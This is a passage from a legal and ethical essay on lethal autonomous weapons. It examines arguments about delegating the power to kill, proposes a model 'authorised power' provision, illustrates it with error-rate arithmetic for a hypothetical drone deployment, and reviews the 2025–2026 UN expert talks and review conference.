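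Asaro's argument begins with how people apply the law. A civilian may be attacked only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC's guidance sets three tests for this: the act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against another. A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun in action meets the tests, but one who drives it from a factory to a port does not, though the lorry and the cargo may look identical. Asaro doubts that a program could work through such questions, but holds that even a machine that measurably outperformed people should only advise them, because human judgement is part of what makes a system of justice.

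Military authority passes from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and at every level a responsible person holds both the authority and the responsibility. Officers may delegate judging to another responsible person, but must then oversee that person. Asaro concludes that nobody can delegate the authority to a machine, because a machine cannot be responsible.

The comparison with justice is open to doubt, because Asaro describes due process as a right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding, and a soldier targeted by an enemy has no such right, even when the enemy is human. Asaro would presumably answer that the person who fires should still think about the life at stake, even if the victim cannot plead for it.

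The bigger difficulty is that "cannot" is ambiguous. It might mean that commanders must not delegate the authority, in which case launching the drone is a wrongful attempt to do so. Or it might mean that delegation to a machine is impossible, because a machine, like any other tool, cannot hold authority. In that case, the company commander who launched the drone kept the authority and used it. Asaro needs the first meaning, but the remark that machines are not responsible agents supports the second at least as well.

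### The power of life and death

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions when governments began to discuss autonomous weapons. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called for national moratoria on these weapons and argued that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings, because machines have no morality and cannot die. In Heyns's view, a person should have to decide on each killing and live with it afterwards, even if the victim is an enemy fighter and machines would save lives overall. Heyns (2017) added that people facing such a weapon have no way, "futile or not", to appeal to the enemy's humanity.

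Heyns's report also contains much of the material for a reply. It describes humans as remaining in a "wider loop", because they set the weapon's goals, switch it on and can sometimes switch it off. It also warns that a robot's autonomy is nothing like free will. If so, it is hard to see how the robot holds a power of life and death in the way that a judge or a king might. A flood can also kill people without holding this kind of power over them. The report's conclusions are milder than its argument. They put the burden on governments to show that particular uses should be permitted, which assumes that some might be.

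Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues that critics of autonomous weapons assume too much of human soldiers. Decades of psychological research suggest that people in danger do not reliably see accurately, reason well or control their fear and anger. Heller thinks machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. This argument concerns results, so it does not address the view that a person should bear the moral burden of killing. But it weakens the assumption that a soldier makes a deliberate decision before each death, because a frightened soldier may not make one.

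According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, opponents of autonomous weapons have also struggled to agree on a feature that all of these weapons share, that no other weapons have, and that is always incompatible with dignity. Failure to value the life taken is not unique to autonomous weapons, because an artillery shell does not value it either.

### The freedom to hold fire

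In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) try to supply that feature. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey humanitarian law better than people do. They still object to the weapons because the law of war permits but never requires soldiers to attack legitimate targets. A soldier can always decline to shoot, while an autonomous weapon operating without human control attacks every target it has permission to attack.

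Shany and Shereshevsky use an example from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, and did not shoot him, although the law would have allowed it. Others have used such stories to praise compassion, but critics can reply that soldiers also feel hatred. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this objection by valuing the choice itself, whatever the motive. They think having that choice preserves the soldier's own humanity and lets his target believe he might still be spared.

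This strengthens the first premise where Lieblich's version is weakest, because it gives a reason to want discretion even when every target is a soldier and every attack is lawful. It also fits the idea of a permission. Brigade's order allowed the company commander to use a drone but did not require it. But once the drone was launched, that permission worked like an instruction to destroy anything that matched.

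But the article weakens the second premise. If programmers enable a lawful attack on a legitimate target, Shany and Shereshevsky find it unclear what morally separates the programmers' decision from a soldier's. They answer that the soldier can still change course. They also do not call for an absolute ban. A weapon that greatly reduced suffering might be justified, and the argument would be weaker if engineers built machines that imitated human restraint.

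Their argument is open to several objections. Humanitarian law may not require a soldier to fire, but a lawful order from a superior does, so commanders hold much of the freedom to spare someone, and they keep it until the weapon is launched. Orwell, who served in a militia, was under no order to shoot. An army can also write a target profile that is narrower than the law, for example by excluding vehicles that are driving away from the village. This allows only a crude kind of mercy, because someone has to think of each exception beforehand, and nobody would have anticipated the man holding up his trousers whom Orwell spared. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) treats dignity arguments as claims to moral rights for combatants that humanitarian law does not now cover, which leaves their supporters with a good deal to prove. The argument also does not apply when the target is an unmanned radar,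 because there is no person to spare.

Shany and Shereshevsky hold that their objection does not apply to software that recommends targets, because the user keeps the formal ability to refuse. They leave open whether the software is accurate enough to be lawful. But the officer who approved 200 addresses without opening the files could formally have refused each one. If that ability is enough to satisfy their argument, the argument offers very little protection. Otherwise, the freedom to refuse has to include the time and information to use it, as most accounts of meaningful human control require.

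Shany and Shereshevsky do not think existing humanitarian law clearly bans these weapons, and they find human rights law more promising. The UN's Human Rights Committee, of which Heyns and Shany were then members, wrote that States should not put autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgement into operation unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. The committee did not decide that their use could never meet that condition. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer a new rule made for the purpose, so the claim that no authorisation could ever be lawful is, for now, a proposal.

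### If the weapon is only a tool

The best reply to the whole argument is that launching an autonomous weapon delegates nothing, because the weapon is a tool and only people receive permission to use force. On this view, Asaro is right that authority passes only between people, but his premise is no objection to launching the weapon, because the launch transfers no authority.

This reply can draw on Schmitt (2013), who distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that people sometimes use unlawfully, and criticises Human Rights Watch for blurring the two. If the drone is a lawful weapon, the farmer's death is an objection to that launch on that road but not to other launches.

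Asaro anticipates the reply and denies that these systems are simply weapons. In Asaro's view, they are automated systems that control weapons, so the law should address how the use of force begins as well as the object that does the damage. Crootof (2018) observes that people describe autonomous weapons either as more independent versions of existing weapons or as robotic soldiers, and that such analogies help people support whatever story they want to tell.

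The tool reply seems right about who acts, but it does not show that the act is acceptable. English landowners used to protect their gardens with spring guns, which fired when an intruder walked into a wire. In 1825 one of these guns shot a young man in the leg after he climbed a garden wall to fetch a stray peahen. Had the owner been in the garden, he would have seen that the intruder was after a bird. He had put up no warning, and a court made him pay damages. Parliament banned most spring guns in 1827. The owner was liable because of what he had used this tool to do, and nobody had to believe that it was his deputy.

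So the duty of discretion still applies despite the reply, at least where civilians may be present, but it falls on the person who launches the weapon. To meet it, that person's judgement at launch must be good enough to cover everything the weapon might attack.

### What an officer can still authorise

If authorised power means power granted to the weapon, the argument against delegating the power to kill to a machine defeats the standard. Defenders of the weapon cannot save this reading by replying that the weapon is only a tool, because a tool needs no authority.

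Lieblich and Benvenisti treat an attack as a State's use of power over individuals. This premise creates a problem if the power to kill belongs to the State, because a State's right to fight a war does not settle whether it has properly considered the people a particular weapon is used against, just as a ministry's power to award grants does not show that it has read a given application.

The authorised power standard best withstands this argument when the power belongs to the person who uses the weapon or orders its use. That person can hold authority, exercise discretion and answer for both. But the duty to exercise discretion limits what they can be authorised to do. A single judgement may be enough for a ship's gun operating for a few minutes over an empty sea, but it cannot be enough for a drone operating over a farm road for two hours, unless the brigade also requires the drone to hold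 its fire whenever the observers' last report is more than a few minutes old.

Shany and Shereshevsky's point adds a condition that an ordinary order might leave out. A permission remains a permission only if its holder can decide not to use it, and the holder should keep that ability for as long as the weapon can attack. The company commander therefore needs either a working link to the drone or a flight so short that deciding to launch is practically the same as deciding to strike.

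## Writing authorised power into law

A brigade's next order could require its autonomous weapons to have a working radio link or a very short flight. Enemy forces would have no duty to do the same, and the brigade's next commander could drop the requirement. A legal rule would be harder to escape, but it would have to be precise enough for a tired staff officer to apply.

### What the rule would have to settle

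The rule has to identify who can give permission. If it required only a human's permission, a contractor or any sergeant could give it. National law or military regulations can name which posts hold this power. Armed groups have no such laws, but Additional Protocol II to the Geneva Conventions covers only groups "under responsible command", so the rule could refer to whoever holds that command.

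An officer also has to be able to check the limits before launch. "Attack only military objectives" can't be checked, because it repeats the law and nobody can look at a drone on its launcher and see whether it will comply. A map square, a finishing time and a number of attacks are much easier to check, since the officer can read the settings and count the drones. With a list of vehicle types, the officer can check that the software's list matches the one in the order, but only tests can show how well the drone distinguishes tanks from tractors.

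Permission should end when the facts behind it change, so someone who learns of a change needs a duty to suspend it. Governments disagree about how far such a duty can go. A proposal in the last week of the 2026 expert talks would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore is right that people cannot do this in the seconds before a shot, but a captain can still switch off an air-defence gun between attacks, and a duty to suspend permission need not require more than that.

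After a strike, an investigator has to be able to compare it with the permission given. The records would include the order, the test results the commander saw, and the sensor data. Single-use drones destroy their own data when they explode, so the record ends at launch unless the drone transmits data before impact.

Breach needs a consequence too, which the American directive leaves to ordinary military law. Punishment should depend on fault, but compensation need not.

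### A model provision

The following text is only an illustration, and no State or organisation has proposed it.

1. Nobody may activate an autonomous weapon without written permission from a commander who has the legal power to order the attack.
2. The permission must state the types of target, the area, the period, the maximum number of engagements and any conditions on which it depends. It must name the tested version of the weapon and stay within the uses that the weapon's legal review approved.
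3. Before giving permission, the commander must know how often that version misidentifies objects in similar surroundings, and must have good reason to believe that attacks within the limits will be lawful.
4. The commander and anyone using the weapon must suspend the permission when they learn that a condition no longer holds. A weapon that has received no signal for 20 minutes must stop attacking.
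5. The party using the weapon must keep the permission, the test results, the weapon's available data and a log of suspensions for ten years. After any strike outside the limits, it must give them to investigators from outside the chain of command.
6. States must punish people who knowingly or negligently breach these duties, and must compensate the victims of any strike outside the limits. Permission never makes an unlawful attack lawful.

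The 20-minute and ten-year figures serve only to make the text concrete, and negotiators would surely argue over both. The duty to know the misidentification rate matters more, because it makes human knowledge a condition of valid permission. Without that duty, a commander could comply by filling in a form. The provision does not require a new signature for every shot, so a ship's captain could rely on standing orders that contained the necessary figures.

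### Eight drones over a valley

Suppose a brigade commander expects an armoured attack through a farming valley and signs a permission with these limits.

| Limit | Figure |
|---|---|
| **Area** | 5 km by 4 km, or 20 square kilometres |
| **Period** | 05:00 to 07:00 |
| **Targets** | Tanks and tracked infantry fighting vehicles |
| **Engagements** | Eight at most |
| **Condition** | Suspend if observers count more than 25 civilian vehicles within an hour |

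Article 36 uses the word "envelope" for the time and space in which a weapon senses, analyses and strikes without human engagement. The envelope here is 20 square kilometres for two hours. The brigade can enforce the limit of eight engagements by launching only eight single-use drones. The think tank CNAS (2021) describes an earlier example, an American missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles, each able to search for and attack armoured vehicles. A commander who fired one such missile could be sure that it would make no more than six strikes.

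Suppose 5 per cent of the drones' attacks hit something other than a listed vehicle, and count each of those strikes as wrongful, even if the mistake was reasonable. If all eight drones attack, the expected number of wrongful strikes is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. The commander is accepting a chance of 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent, that at least one drone will hit something the permission does not cover.

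Lawyers would disagree about whether the commander may accept it. The ICRC holds that every possible strike must be lawful, and by that standard this permission would probably fail unless civilians had left the valley. Other lawyers would treat the 0.4 as expected civilian harm and weigh it against the value of stopping an armoured attack.

The limits partly cap the total damage. No more than eight strikes can go wrong, however badly the recognition software fails, and if the drones keep to their settings, every strike will happen in the valley before seven o'clock. But a strike on a bus with forty passengers counts as one engagement. The cap also applies to each permission separately, so a brigade that signs thirty in a month can launch 240 drones, with an expected 12 wrongful strikes.

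Errors may also come in groups. The 34 per cent figure holds only if each mistake is independent of the others. If the software always mistakes one model of combine harvester for a tank, all eight drones could attack eight harvesters leaving a depot together.

The limits do not cap the error rate either, because it depends on the traffic as well as the drone. Suppose tests show that the drone attacks 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles it inspects and 1 per cent of the civilian ones. The brigade expects ten armoured and fifty civilian vehicles in the two hours, and one drone inspects each vehicle once. With enough drones, there would be an average of nine correct attacks and 0.5 wrongful ones, which gives the error rate of about 5 per cent. Now suppose the enemy is late and it is market day, so two armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones come through. The drones would attack an average of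 1.8 armoured vehicles and two civilian ones. Over half the strikes would be wrongful, and there would be five times as many wrongful strikes as the commander expected, even though the drones had stayed inside the area, the period and the cap.

A smaller area or a shorter period reduces wrongful strikes only if the drones then meet fewer civilians. The condition on traffic reduces them more. With 100 civilian vehicles an hour, the observers would reach their limit after about 15 minutes, by which time the drones would have made 0.25 wrongful strikes on average. If jamming blocked the order to suspend, the drones would continue for up to another 20 minutes and inspect up to 33 more civilian vehicles. That would add 0.33 wrongful strikes, for a total of about 0.6 instead of two. The condition depends on observers who can see the whole valley, but an army often sends drones to places where it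 cannot post observers.

### Existing law that could carry the rule

States could build on the weapons reviews they are already required to conduct. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaigning organisation takes its name, requires a State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Because the test covers "some" circumstances, reviewers can approve a drone for use against tank columns in open country and refuse it for farm roads. They are also the natural choice to record its misidentification rate in each setting.

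As Singapore pointed out in Geneva, a weapons review considers a weapon's normal or expected use. It cannot cover everything an officer might later do with the weapon, so the model provision ties each permission to the uses the review approved. A bigger weakness is that each State reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Some States, including Türkiye, have not joined the protocol. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the experts on 4 September 2026 that it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations.

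The rules on precautions in attack could cover both the duty to learn the error rate, as part of verifying targets, and the duty to suspend. But Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object selected. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and singling out the individual target. Brigade can do much of this before launch by studying the valley, reading the drone's test results and establishing that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but it cannot know which vehicle a drone will pick. If Sari is right, a signed permission can never complete the verification, and the case for using the drone depends on how well the drone itself makes the final check.

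Some lawyers deny that the rules on precautions require human judgement at that last stage. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes a related view of distinction, arguing that the principle will probably limit when, where and how armies use autonomous weapons but does not support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. That view favours a rule that limits their use, but it doesn't settle who must set the limits.

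Rules of engagement are the quickest route, since a government could put the whole model provision into them without anyone else's approval. A soldier who broke them could face discipline for disobeying orders. But the rules bind only that government's army, and the government can change them overnight, usually in secret.

European human rights law has more force. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. The Swiss politician Damien Cottier examined what this means for autonomous weapons in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a 2022 report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention. He concludes that each State's law must set out the "limited circumstances in which the use of these weapons is authorised". This is the closest existing legal duty to authorised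 power. Cottier acknowledges that the case law concerns other weapons, but argues that autonomous ones should not face a laxer standard.

In one of those cases, Greek police fired at a driver in 1995 after he jumped a red light near the American embassy in Athens and crashed through their roadblocks. He survived. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated Article 2, partly because its law on police firearms dated from the German occupation and gave officers too little guidance. The Court did not need to find that the police had meant to kill him. By analogy, a State could break Article 2 by deploying autonomous weapons under vague rules, even before anyone proved that a particular commander was at fault.

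War complicates this because the Convention lets States derogate from Article 2 for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war, and because the Court has changed its approach to a State's attacks on people in another country. In 2021 it held that Russia's attacks during the five days of active fighting with Georgia mostly fell outside the Convention, but in 2025 it held Russia responsible for attacks in Ukraine. Russia left the Convention in 2022, and the United States and Israel have never been parties to it. Cottier's report also goes beyond authorisation, treating human control as the crucial point, and would require the user State to test its weapons and verify the settings in which it can lawfully use them.

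### What the negotiators wrote

The Group of Governmental Experts worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds. The central rule of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. The table compares the text's measures with the model provision.

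| | Rolling text of December 2025 | Model provision |
|---|---|---|
| **Authoriser** | A "responsible chain of command and control" | A commander with the power to order the attack |
| **Limits** | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, without figures | The same, with figures in each permission |
| **Suspension** | Deactivation "in a timely manner", or a feature such as self-destruction | A duty to suspend, and an automatic stop after 20 minutes without a signal |
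| **Records** | Internal mechanisms for investigation and reporting, but no duty to keep records | Ten years, and access for outside investigators |
| **Breach** | "Individual accountability" under existing law | Punishment for fault, and compensation without it |

The December text does not use the term "authorised power". The word "authority" occurs once, in a passage about the authority of legal principles, and no clause requires anyone to authorise a particular use. A chain of command presumably includes people who can give permission, but an army could satisfy the chain-of-command clause without being able to show who permitted a given flight.

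The experts' final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel had wanted the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. In March the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The American phrase would be hard to breach, since an officer who meant well and took some care could usually claim to have met it.

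The final report omits the provision most useful to investigators, which called on States to make the effects of these weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. An earlier draft had included it, but the December text dropped it, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January. Similar provisions were back in the draft by 1 September but were removed again before the final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the States that weakened the report. The final text also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations.

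Some delegations objected to the word "shall" in one paragraph because they considered it treaty language. The chair deleted the paragraph rather than change the word to "should", which might have weakened duties that States already had, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. A provision that repeatedly uses "must", as the model provision does, would meet the same resistance.

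Türkiye made the statement closest to an authorised power standard. It joined the consensus on the understanding that one of the measures of control does not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". On this reading, prior human permission is enough for what the weapon does within those parameters. But Türkiye did not specify who may give that permission or what they must know, and the statement is only one State's interpretation of a non-binding text.

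The ICRC defended the measures of control as a minimum and pointed out that they prescribe no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration. It also asked the group to restore the number of engagements, which the chair's latest suggestions had left out. The model provision avoids a dispute over thresholds by requiring a figure in every permission without setting a universal one. That would make the provision easier to agree on, but it would also increase the risk of abuse.

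### The review conference of November 2026

The final report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 States said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters of negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's members.

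Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report carried in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States had suggested spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU. In September, Russia's delegate had already told a preparatory meeting that he or she saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each State to choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

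Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of these States could block the proposal. The conference ended in a compromise early on Saturday, 21 November. A group of governmental experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 States had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

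A rule on permissions might have a better chance in those two years than a rule on human control, because the United States, Israel and Turkey mostly object to the idea of constant control over the weapon. They might still refuse a rule that includes outside investigators and compensation, and the rule would be much weaker without those provisions.

Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as states did over landmines. Cottier's draft resolution, which a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly adopted unanimously, invites governments to consider starting the work within the Council of Europe if the Geneva talks seem to have no chance of success. A regional treaty would not bind Russia or the United States, but it would cover many of the European armies now buying these weapons.

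### Paperwork, self-approval and secrecy

A permission can easily become a formality. Bangladesh warned the experts that a reference to direct or indirect control should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". A brigade could use a template for its permissions and have a commander sign forty a night, much as the officer did with the 200 addresses.

Predicted figures offer some protection because investigators can check them against results. If the prediction is 0.4 wrongful strikes per permission and investigators keep finding two, then either the tests were bad or the commander ignored the traffic, and the army has a reason to find out which. An army could also limit how many permissions one person may sign in a night. Neither measure works well behind enemy lines, where nobody can count the wrongful strikes.

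A harder problem is that the model provision lets a State approve its own conduct. The State appoints its own commanders, reviews its own weapons and sets its own limits, so it could sign a formally valid permission covering 2,000 square kilometres for a month. Part of the reply is that the law of war has always relied on States' own officers, and nobody concludes from this that its rules on prisoners are worthless. A month-long permission also would not override the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, and would very probably break them.

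That reply does not help much if the State also judges whether it broke those rules. Fixed outer limits would help more. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons restricted to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude a civilian lorry that soldiers are temporarily using. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. No commander could waive these limits. If States accepted them, the permission would only have to govern the remaining uses, a more suitable role for a document that each State writes for itself.

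Secrecy could make the records useless, and the farmer's family would probably never see the permission. Türkiye insisted that the experts' report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Few armies would publish a drone's error rate, since an enemy could use it to design decoys.

Records can be useful even if they are not public. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike killed many civilians. After the press revealed that the defence ministry had known more about the civilian deaths than it admitted, Germany's top general lost his post, the former defence minister resigned from the cabinet, and parliament opened an inquiry. Prosecutors examined what the colonel had known and closed the case. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights reviewed their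 investigation and found it adequate. Nobody went to prison, but people outside the chain of command examined the order and the information behind it. That scrutiny required a free press, a parliament and a court, and many States that use autonomous weapons lack at least one of these.

A treaty could also discourage States from keeping permissions secret. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice. The Court asked to see the Royal Navy's orders for the passage, Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. A State that withheld the record of a drone's permission could hope for the same treatment, unless the treaty required courts to presume that a strike was unauthorised when the State produced no such record.
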